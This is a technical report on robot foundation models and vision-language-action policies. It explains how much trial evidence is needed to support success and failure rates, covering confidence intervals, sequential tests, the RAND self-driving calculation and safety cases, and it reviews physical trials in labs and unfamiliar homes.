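# Robot foundation models in open-world settings: the evidence on reliability, rare events and human intervention

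## What robot foundation models are and what reliability would mean

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on broad data and then use, with or without further training, to control robots on many tasks. In the older approach, engineers trained a separate network for each robot and each task, and often for a single room. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) places both approaches in a ranking of control methods. The lowest level is fixed trajectories, followed by programs that adjust to a sensor reading, and then networks specialised for one problem on one set of hardware. Foundation models are one level higher because they can be adapted to another task or another robot body with a modest amount of fine-tuning. The highest level is a machine that needs only an instruction or a demonstration on the spot.

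A robot's policy turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A generalist policy is meant for many tasks, places or robot bodies. The best-known kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google model.

### The control loop

A VLA controls a robot by going round a loop. Three things go in: pictures from one or more cameras, an instruction in ordinary words, and the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. A short run of future movements, an action chunk, comes out. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as

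$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ stands for everything that goes in at time $t$ (the images, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the joint readings) and $A_t$ for a chunk of $H$ successive movements. The policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution, and the robot samples from it. So the same scene can produce different movements on two evenings.

The policy in *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) takes input laid out like a chat message. In one example, the message contains an instruction to pour wine into a glass and put the glass on the table, images from three cameras, the robot's state, and the question "What action should the robot take?" The policy outputs a chunk of numbers. In OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, each movement is seven numbers that set how the gripper shifts and turns and whether it closes.

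Models predict movements in chunks because large networks are slow. A big VLA may produce only a few outputs per second, while the robot needs tens or hundreds of commands in that time. With chunks, one computation produces $H$ movements. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), chunking also makes motion smoother and limits the build-up of errors. But a chunk of fifty movements at fifty per second lasts one second, and a robot that executes the whole chunk before using a new image cannot react to anything that happens during that second. Some systems compute the next chunk while the current one runs, which removes the pauses between chunks, but the movements already under way are still based on older images.

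Most VLAs also use only the current images, so once a cupboard door hides a plate, the policy has no information about the plate.

Robot control is harder to get right than labelling photographs because a robot's mistakes change what it sees next. If a clumsy push moves a cup, the next image may show it in a position that no training example contained. Hong and Ren (2026) argue formally in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* that fitting a fixed set of data is not enough, because a policy must also perform well on the sequences of situations that its own actions bring about.

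### Training a VLA

Training usually starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train it to output robot movements. RT-2 represents these movements as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, instead adds a smaller "action expert", a second set of weights that takes the larger network's internal signals as input and generates continuous movements. Many developers keep web questions and captions in the training mix so that the model does not lose what it learned about objects and words.

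The robot data come mostly from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot's arms through a task while a computer records images, joint readings and commands. OpenVLA was trained on about 970,000 such demonstrations and π0 on about 10,000 hours. Both datasets are small compared with the text on the internet. They are hard to enlarge, according to *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026), because every recorded movement is tied to a particular robot body, somebody has to carry it out physically, and a failure may break the robot or the objects it handles.

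Post-training then adapts the model to a particular robot or task. Developers usually do this with more imitation learning, and several research groups have used only about 50 demonstrations per task. Developers can also let the robot practise, then train the model on its attempts and an expert's corrections. Hong and Ren express the choice as a weight between 0 (learning only from a fixed dataset) and 1 (learning only from new data gathered by running the policy). The choice affects reliability because the new data includes situations caused by the policy's own mistakes, which clean demonstrations may not include. Both kinds of data have gaps. Embo (2026), a start-up that sells the rival approach of learning from internet video, argues that demonstrations cannot cover every object or situation a robot will meet, and that narrow claim seems right.

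Not every current system is a single VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that pairs a reasoning model, which plans the steps, talks to people and tracks progress, with a VLA, which controls the robot's movements. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows a general-purpose model controlling an arm without a VLA. The model issues a command such as "grasp" or "move until contact", checks the wrist camera, and issues the next. This loop is the same as a VLA's, but it takes between two and twenty turns for a whole task instead of several per second.

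### What a world model adds

A policy outputs the robot's next movement, while a world model predicts what will happen, given what the robot has seen and what it does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define world models by function in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*. A network that only chooses movements or only scores how well a task is going doesn't qualify, because it doesn't predict how the scene will change. The prediction can take the form of video, object positions, contacts or a compressed numerical code. The researchers also warn that a believable video may not be useful if, for example, an object in it vanishes or rises with a gripper that never touched it.

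World models can generate extra training data, but four other roles matter more for judging reliability.

A world model can be part of the policy. A world action model (WAM) predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together, which Kadam and Parsa write as $p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t)$, where $O_{t+1:t+k}$ is the next $k$ frames. Most WAMs start from a video generator instead of a vision-language model, in the hope that a network trained on a lot of video has learned how things slide, fall and fold, which captions rarely describe. The WAM DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with real camera images after every chunk so that prediction errors in the frames do not accumulate.

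A world model can set subgoals for a robot by generating images of the scene a few seconds ahead, such as one with the cup already on the counter. A separate policy then works towards each image. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 uses this approach. A person could in principle check the image before the robot moves, which they could not do with a list of joint angles. But if the image shows an impossible scene, the policy will pursue a goal it cannot reach.

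A world model can also replace the real environment during testing. The policy outputs a movement, the world model predicts the images that would follow, and the policy responds to those images, all without moving a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats this use as distinct from training a policy in imagined scenes, because a test must show whether the policy would succeed in reality. Wang and colleagues caution that a learned simulator may rank policies correctly and still be unsafe to train against if the policy can exploit its errors.

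At run time, a world model can act as a monitor. Before the robot moves, the model predicts the outcomes of candidate movements, and software checks or ranks them. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes this use as validation at decision time. Software can also compare the model's predictions with what the cameras then show and raise an alarm when the two diverge. However, if the world model learned from the same data as the policy, objects unfamiliar to the policy are probably unfamiliar to the world model too, so the monitor may be least reliable in the situations where it is most needed.

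### Clearing a kitchen table

Suppose a family asks a two-armed robot on wheels to clear the kitchen table after dinner. The table has plates, glasses, cutlery, a half-full bowl of soup, paper napkins and somebody's phone on it. The dishes should go on the counter, the napkins should go in the bin, and the phone should stay where it is.

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the instruction until the robot stops or time runs out. The success rate is the share of rollouts that end with every object in the right place. Task progress gives partial credit, so a robot that moves eight of ten objects correctly scores 80% for progress, but the rollout still counts as a failure.

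The kitchen is an open-world setting if its objects, layout, people and events were neither fixed in advance nor present in training. Openness comes in degrees. If a developer spends a week recording demonstrations in this kitchen, the training data will include its plates and cupboards but not the guests who come on Friday. Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or passed its tests and those in which it now operates. It can be as ordinary as a new tablecloth or low sun through the window.

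A rare event is a situation or failure so infrequent that ordinary testing is unlikely to include it. Examples are a cracked glass breaking in the gripper, or a child reaching for a spoon just as the gripper closes on it. If such an event happens at one dinner in a thousand, a trial of fifty dinners will probably miss it. A household that eats dinner at home every day will see it about once every three years, and a company with robots in a thousand such homes will see it about once a day.

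An intervention is any act by a person that changes what the robot does during the task. A parent who calls out "leave the phone" intervenes, and so does someone who presses the stop button. A distant worker can intervene by giving advice or approval while the robot controls its own movements (remote assistance) or by driving the arms directly (teleoperation). Stopping a robot does not always put it in a safe state, meaning one in which people can leave it without harm, such as with the bowl down and the arms still. A robot that freezes with the soup bowl tilted over a child's lap is still unsafe. Parada describes a benchmark that tests whether a reasoning model asks for human help when it is uncertain, and a function that brings the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. Under the definition above, the automatic stop is not an intervention, and a request for help leads to one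 only if somebody answers it.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The robot can clear a table" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can leave the next wide open.

The claim that a robot can do a task may mean that it has done the task once. A single unedited recording of the robot working without help is enough to show this. The recording shows little else, because the policy samples its movements and so could move differently on another attempt, and because viewers can't tell how many attempts came before the recorded one.

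Reliability may mean that the robot completes a task most of the time in a familiar place. Measuring this requires counting attempts as well as successes, and defining success beforehand. Long tasks are harder because every step has to succeed. If a robot clearing a table handles each of ten objects correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it clears the whole table in about 90% of attempts.

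A stronger meaning of reliability is that the robot also succeeds in new places. Testing this takes many kitchens as well as many dinners, because a hundred dinners in one kitchen provide little evidence about how the robot would perform in another. π0.5's developers tested the VLA in new places by having it clean unfamiliar homes. It also matters what is new, because a new room with familiar objects is an easier test than a new task. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks outside the training distribution.

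In the strongest sense, reliability means that the robot does the task for months without causing harm. Success rates do not measure this, because a robot can put every dish in its place and still scald someone on the way, and some failures, such as leaving a fork on the table, are harmless. The relevant measure is harm per unit of exposure, such as per hour, task or mile of operation. Ordinary failures also add up over time, and a robot that succeeds on 95% of evenings still fails on about 18 a year. Over months of use, grippers wear, furniture moves and visitors arrive. If somebody rescues the robot twice a week, a clean record reflects that person's work as well as the robot's. Kube and colleagues, who drew up 149 criteria for industrial use, similarly conclude that progress depends less on isolated benchmark successes than on safety, real-time operation, robust perception and integration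 with the rest of the plant.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers and companies study these claims in very different ways, and each way suits some questions better than others.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Statistical theory | How many attempts or hours does it take to support a given failure rate? |
| Trials on physical robots | How often does this policy finish this task in these places? |
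| Simulation benchmarks | Which changes of lighting, camera angle or layout make a policy fail? |
| Tests inside learned simulators | Which policies look worse, and which unusual situations deserve a physical trial? |
| Developers' demonstrations | Has the robot done the task at least once? |
| Records of robots at work | How many failures, interventions and injuries occur per hour of real use? |
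| Studies of failure detection and supervision | Does a warning come early enough, and can a person act on it in time? |

Kadam and Parsa arrange evaluation methods from the cheap and repeatable to those close to real deployment, but no single method on that scale is sufficient for rare events. No one will test a robot by repeatedly putting a child's hand under a closing gripper. A simulator can repeat the scene any number of times, but the results are only as good as its model of hands, grip and reaction time. Records from working robots can include the real event, but estimating how often it happens requires someone to have logged both the event and the hours in which nothing happened.

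## How many trials it takes to show that a robot is reliable

Suppose the table-clearing robot succeeds at nine dinners out of ten. Its observed success rate is 90%, but its true success rate, the share it would reach over an endless run of similar dinners, could be quite different because luck can strongly affect the result of only ten dinners. A robot with a true success rate of 70% would still succeed at nine or ten dinners in about 15% of sets of ten dinners.

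### The interval around nine in ten

The standard model treats each rollout as the toss of a weighted coin. If the true success rate is $p$ and no rollout affects another, the probability of exactly $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

A confidence interval runs this calculation backwards and collects the values of $p$ that the result does not rule out. In the exact version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower end is the $p$ at which nine or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

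$$10p^9(1-p) + p^{10} = 0.025, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.555$$

At the upper end, nine or fewer successes would have that same probability. This means $1 - p^{10} = 0.025$, which gives $p \approx 0.997$. Nine successes in ten are therefore compatible with any true rate from about 55% to 99.7%. (The "95%" describes the method: if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.)

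Approximate formulas give somewhat different intervals. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which runs from 60% to 98% for nine successes in ten trials and from 72% to 100% for ten in ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty of ten trials at about 30 points either way near a 50% success rate and 19 points near 90%. The second figure would allow a success rate of 109%, so the exact interval is safer near 100%. More trials narrow the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. The exact interval is about 78% to 97% for 45 successes in 50 trials, and about 82% to 95% for 90 in 100. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials for any claim about a single task.

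Physical evaluations rarely include that many trials. The Toyota Research Institute ran 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and its team warned of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calls that warning the strongest sentence in this literature.

### Comparing two policies and stopping early

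Showing that a new policy beats the old one takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If a researcher runs 20 trials, looks at the result and runs 20 more if it is unclear, the risk of a false alarm in an ordinary test rises above 5%, because each look is another chance to get a "significant" result by luck. Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The researcher first fixes the acceptable risk of error and a maximum number of trials. Software then works out, for every possible running score, whether to stop or go on. It spreads the permitted error over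 all the looks, so the total stays within the limit whenever the test ends.

The saving depends on the gap between the policies' success rates. In a towel-folding task, a briefly trained policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a longer-trained one in 92%, and STEP would have told them apart after 19 trials of each. Two open VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, were much closer. They put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and no sequential method could separate them. If those were the true rates, a decision would take about 500 trials per policy. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, but detecting an eight-point gap still takes hundreds.

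Partial credit can shorten a comparison further. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, treat the comparison as a series of bets on the new policy. The bettor starts with a capital of $X_0 = 1$, which changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the task progress of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is the stake, chosen before each pair of trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the bettor cannot expect to gain, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the new policy is better. If the stake is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 and the old one 0.4 in every pair, the capital grows by 20% per pair and passes 20 on the 17th.

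On hardware data from the Toyota trials, this method needed 286 rollouts, compared with 500 in the original plan and 376 for STEP, which uses only success or failure. A policy that makes more progress on average may still finish the task less often, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which of the two matters. A policy can also outperform another without being good enough to use.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

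Now suppose the robot has cleared 50 tables without a failure. If its true failure rate is $f$, the probability of $n$ clean rollouts is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$ when $f$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, which gives the "rule of three" its name. For 50 clean trials, it puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). Fifty perfect dinners therefore can't rule out a robot that would spoil about 21 dinners a year.

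Showing that serious failures are rare takes many more trials. To show that a robot causes at most one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 tasks without one. One robot doing 50 tasks a day would take more than 16 years, and 100 such robots would take 60 days. A single serious failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 tasks, and two raise it to about 630,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same growth for simulated robots, where 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but the number needed rises steeply once the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

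A robot also has to be much better than the target to have a fair chance of passing. One that just meets the target, failing on average once in 100,000 tasks, would complete 300,000 tasks without a failure only 5% of the time. One that fails a tenth as often would pass about three-quarters of the time.

### Long tasks and second attempts

The compounding errors that held the ten-object table to about 90% lower the success rate further as tasks grow longer. If unloading a dishwasher takes 20 independent steps and each succeeds with probability $q$, the whole task succeeds with probability $q^{20}$, which is about 82% at 99% per step and about 36% at 95%. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.7% of the time. By the rule of three, showing this for one step takes nearly 1,200 attempts without a failure.

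Some steps in a real task are harder than others. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a study of a robot practising without anyone resetting the scene after each attempt, the robot retrieved an object in 30 of 32 attempts but placed it in only 28 of 47 (60%). If a task has 19 steps that each succeed 99% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 50% of the time.

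The multiplication assumes that any mistake ends the task, which is too pessimistic for a robot that can try again. If the robot notices and repairs a share $c$ of its failures, each step succeeds with probability $q + (1-q)c$. If $q$ and $c$ are both 95%, the 20-step task succeeds about 95% of the time, compared with 36% without repairs. If the robot repairs only half its failures, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. Reliability on long tasks may therefore depend as much on recovery as on first-attempt skill.

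Repeated attempts at a task are not always independent. *LEAF* (2026) tests general-purpose models acting as robot policies and gives them up to three attempts per task. It also ran pairs of trials in which two fresh copies of a model received the same previously failed case and the same feedback. The two results agreed in 54 of 60 pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 for Sonnet 5.5. Success seems to depend a good deal on the particular case, so repeated attempts may fail for the same reason. In 34 of the 40 tasks, the scene also returned to its starting state before each retry, which doesn't happen for a robot in a kitchen.

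Retries take time too. Under the better of two practice schedules in *Practice Is Not Free*, 79% of attempts succeeded and the failures took 27% of execution time. A retry can't repair a broken glass or undo a scald, so although recovery weakens the compounding argument for ordinary failures, it does little to weaken it for serious ones.

### Ten thousand robots

If a company has 10,000 robots and each does 50 tasks a day, the fleet does 500,000 tasks a day. At one serious failure per 100,000 tasks, the company would have five serious failures a day, or about 1,800 a year. A household with one robot would wait five and a half years on average for a serious failure, so most owners would reasonably describe the robot as safe.

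If the company wants at most one serious failure a year across the whole fleet, the failure rate has to be below one in about 180 million tasks. Showing this before launch would take about 550 million tasks without a serious failure, which would occupy 100 test robots for 300 years. After launch, evidence accumulates much faster, since the fleet completes 300,000 tasks in under 15 hours, but customers are then exposed to the failures.

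### Where the coin-toss model breaks down

All these figures assume that trials are independent, that the policy doesn't change, and that the test conditions are a fair sample of the conditions of use. Robot trials often violate all three assumptions.

Take independence first. Fifty rollouts in five kitchens, ten in each, contain less information than fifty in fifty kitchens, because a robot that struggles with one kitchen's lighting will struggle there ten times. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

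$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of rollouts per kitchen and $\rho$ the correlation between them. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the fifty rollouts are worth about 13, and the upper bound after a clean record rises from 6% to roughly 20%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same reasoning to claims about unfamiliar objects: the number of objects counts, and the number of rollouts doesn't. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated industrial robot does one job after another without a reset, each job starts from whatever state the last one left behind. Its developers therefore recommend treating the whole run as the unit, or correcting for the dependence, and they warn that such corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs.

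Failures can also come in bursts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons, including an internal state that stays corrupted after a first error and surroundings that grow more stressful. It also shows that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. One explanation is that a long clean run could come from a good system or from a system with clustered failures that is between bursts, while an isolated failure followed by normal operation is some evidence against clustering. The problem is worse in a fleet, because thousands of robots may run the same network. An average of five failures a day could then mean weeks without a failure followed by a hundred on the first evening of a heatwave.

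The assumption of a fixed policy fails whenever the developer retrains the network. The 300,000 tasks completed without a failure show the reliability only of the version that carried them out. An update that fixes how the robot handles glasses may also change how it handles knives, and the size of that change is unknown without further evidence.

Under distribution shift, a success rate measured in one set of conditions can't be assumed to hold in another. Snyder and Hancock's team ran one policy on a spill-cleaning task 50 times with a white towel and a short blue mug, much as in training, and it succeeded 80% of the time. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded in 28% of 50 trials. The exact confidence interval for the first set of trials is about 66% to 90%, but it applies only to the conditions tested. More trials with the white towel would have narrowed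 that interval without showing how the policy performs with the checkered one.

### The RAND calculation

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns cars. In *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For a required reliability $R$ per mile and confidence $C$, the number of failure-free miles is

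$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

This is the exact form of the rule of three, and three divided by 1.09 per 100 million gives the study's figure of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take far longer.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
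|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They considered their figures optimistic because they treated the human rate as fixed and known, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 and crashes often go unreported. Self-driving fleets have since built up crash records on public roads. Household robots have no human benchmark, because nobody publishes how often people cause injuries such as scalds when they clear tables.

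### Counting what happens more often

The table suggests counting something more common than deaths. A few days after the RAND report drew press coverage, a mailing-list reply from the safety consultancy Adelard, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), argued for counting crashes. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from being fatal when a computer is driving. If crashes were counted, about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

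The argument depends on the ratio between crashes and deaths staying roughly the same. If a self-driving car has fewer scrapes in car parks but more often fails to detect pedestrians at night, its crash rate could fall while its death rate rises. Inferring harm from minor errors is even less reliable for home robots, because there is no established ratio between errors that are easy to count, such as dropped spoons, and injuries such as burns.

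Extreme-value methods try to estimate the step from the data. The analyst records how close each encounter came to a collision, for example by the seconds left before impact, fits a curve to the closest ones and extends it to the point of contact. If $u$ is the threshold for a near miss and $y$ the distance beyond it on a scale of danger, a common choice of curve is

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

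where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ (a different quantity from the betting stake) sets how slowly the tail thins out. The data need not contain a single collision. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) names the underlying assumption: the process has to behave smoothly enough between near misses and accidents for the extrapolation to hold.

Some evidence from roads supports the method. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared its estimates from a 250,000 km field test with crash statistics for rear-end collisions and found the estimates reasonable. More recently, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), researchers have used the method to estimate short-term crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

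However, Åsljung and Fredriksson found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that the choice of danger measure has a large effect on the estimate. The shape of the tail, set by $\xi$, matters just as much. Suppose one task in 1,000 produces a near miss and contact lies ten units of $\sigma$ beyond the threshold. With $\xi$ close to zero, the formula gives one collision in about 22 million tasks. With $\xi = 0.2$, it gives one in 243,000, a rate about 90 times as high. A modest set of near misses may not be enough to tell which value is right.

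For a robot arm, the distance between the gripper and a person's hand could serve as a measure of danger, as could the force on a glass. Other failures have no similar measure. A robot that mistakes drain cleaner for cooking oil may handle the bottle perfectly, and no near misses precede the error.

### Prior evidence and safety cases

Another reply to RAND is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine road miles with what engineers already have reason to believe. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no worse than an ambitious goal $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be the rate the test has to establish. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence that the true rate is no worse than $b$ is at least

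$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The formula is deliberately pessimistic. It assigns all the remaining doubt to a failure rate just above $b$, which is the hardest to detect by testing. With 90% prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, the requirement falls from RAND's 275 million failure-free miles to 69 million. With only 10% prior confidence, it rises to 476 million. For a robot with a target of one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, the same formula requires about 75,000 tasks without a serious failure at 90% prior confidence and about 520,000 at 10%.

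Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods. A robot might have a similar subsystem, such as a force limiter or a protective stop. A VLA's network gives no comparable basis for confidence, and a force limiter does not help with the drain cleaner.

The method can also be used to calculate how many more miles a car must drive after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The same figures apply when an unchanged car is moved to a new city. A developer who retrains a robot policy every month would need very good reasons to think that each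 version is no worse than the last.

Engineers in other industries bring such reasons together in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though no part has broken, which is how a robot policy usually fails. Developers who follow it identify hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, look for the conditions that trigger each hazard, test known and unknown scenarios, and keep monitoring after release. In its example of automatic emergency braking, the hazard is braking for no reason, which must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

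That example still gives a required driving distance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the proposed ways to reduce such distances and found that each had gaps or other serious shortcomings and that none could fully replace field testing.

A safety case can direct testing to the situations that matter. If a dangerous situation arises in a share $w$ of tasks and the robot fails in a share $p_R$ of those, it contributes $w \times p_R$ to the overall failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this decomposition for software, where sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate of at most one in a billion. If a proof covers all but 1% of cases, 30 million clean runs within that 1% are enough. For a robot, suppose a hand comes near the closing gripper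 once in 10,000 tasks. Then 300 clean trials with a dummy hand bound this hazard at about one failure in a million tasks, while testing on ordinary tasks would take three million clean runs. The bound holds only if the dummy behaves like a hand and the estimate of once in 10,000 is right, and that estimate has to come from records of real use.

The records also need enough detail to distinguish a needless stop from a missed hazard. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. They show that if the log lists only "four failures", even cautious calculations from it can be dangerously optimistic.

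In a staged deployment, a developer starts with a small fleet and expands it as the robots keep working without serious failures. A company could begin with 100 robots at 50 tasks a day and wait for 60 days without a serious failure before shipping the next thousand. That would support a failure rate of one in 100,000 tasks, provided the policy did not change in the meantime and the next thousand homes resemble the first hundred.

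## Trials on physical robots in familiar and new places

Most physical trials take place at a workstation, with a table, one or two arms, fixed cameras and an operator who puts the objects back after every attempt. A few take place in real homes. A workstation trial can include enough attempts to compare policies fairly, but it measures their performance only at that workstation. Home trials are closer to real use but slower to run, and the best-known one covered only three homes. The evidence about familiar places is therefore much firmer than the evidence about new ones.

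### Pretrained policies against single-task policies

Developers of robot foundation models assume that training a policy on hundreds of tasks makes it better at each one. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute tested this assumption in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They pretrained a generalist policy, or "large behavior model", on about 1,700 hours of robot data from more than 500 tasks of their own and from public datasets. They then fine-tuned it on one task at a time and compared it with a policy of the same design trained only on that task. The comparison used 1,800 physical rollouts, in batches of 50, and usually 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition.

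The team worked hard to keep the comparison fair. Operators did not know which policy was controlling the robot. They ran every policy once, in random order, on each starting arrangement of objects before setting up the next, so that a change in the light would affect all the policies about equally. To restore an arrangement, they moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image laid over it. They scored each run by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple and whether it had dropped it.

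A separate group of people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts, a total that includes earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original success rating in 2.3% of cases and with 6.3% of the individual answers. Errors of that size hardly matter when one policy succeeds twice as often as another, but in a trial meant to show a failure rate of one in a thousand, scoring mistakes would outnumber the failures.

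On three tasks that were already in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model did better than the single-task policy on two, with no statistically significant difference on the third. After the Toyota team changed the objects or the workstation, it did better in two of five comparisons. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did not beat the single-task policy in any of the eight physical comparisons and did worse in three. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have made this version perform worse. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a generalist policy is more dependable than a specialist before it has been adapted to the job.

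The advantage of pretraining was clearer on five long tasks that were new to the model, such as laying a breakfast table, slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. The fine-tuned model had a higher success rate than the single-task policy on two of the five and made more progress on four. It sometimes laid the whole breakfast table, which the single-task policy never did. Even a version fine-tuned on 15% of the breakfast demonstrations outperformed the single-task policy trained on all of them.

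Pretraining also made policies more robust, at least in simulation, where the team could run more tasks. The fine-tuned model beat the single-task policy on 3 of 16 familiar tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under distribution shift. Both kinds of policy still did worse on most tasks when conditions changed. Fine-tuning also introduced at least one odd fault. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position. The fault did not appear under distribution shift, and it would not have been visible in the team's averages across tasks.

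These trials are good evidence that pretraining helps, but they don't show how reliable the resulting robots are. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. A wider spread of starting positions would have lowered the rates, and more demonstrations would probably have raised them. Each result also comes from a single trained network, so the error bars cover chance variation between rollouts but not the variation from training the same policy again.

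### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues tested a VLA on two-armed wheeled robots in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The model had learned from about 400 hours of similar robots working in about 100 other homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. In each new home the robots received short commands such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model worked out the steps itself. The researchers scored ten trials of each of three tasks: putting dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. If they ran ten trials of every task in every home, that makes about 90 trials, many of them two to five minutes long.

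The researchers concluded that π0.5 could "consistently succeed" at a variety of tasks in each home. However, they measured task progress, so robots earned points for unfinished jobs. A robot could score 75% despite a minor failure, such as putting only three of four dishes in the sink, or putting an item away but leaving the drawer open.

The researchers excluded some cancelled episodes from the results, and the reasons for cancelling included robot failures and lack of time. That is reasonable in a study of what the model has learned, since a broken motor is not a fault in the network, but a family that buys the robot will still experience the breakdown as a failure.

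Three homes are also a small sample. Under the earlier correction for clustered trials, with the same illustrative correlation of 0.3, the 90 rollouts provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The trial is strong evidence that π0.5 can work in homes it has never seen, but only weak evidence of its success rate across new homes in general.

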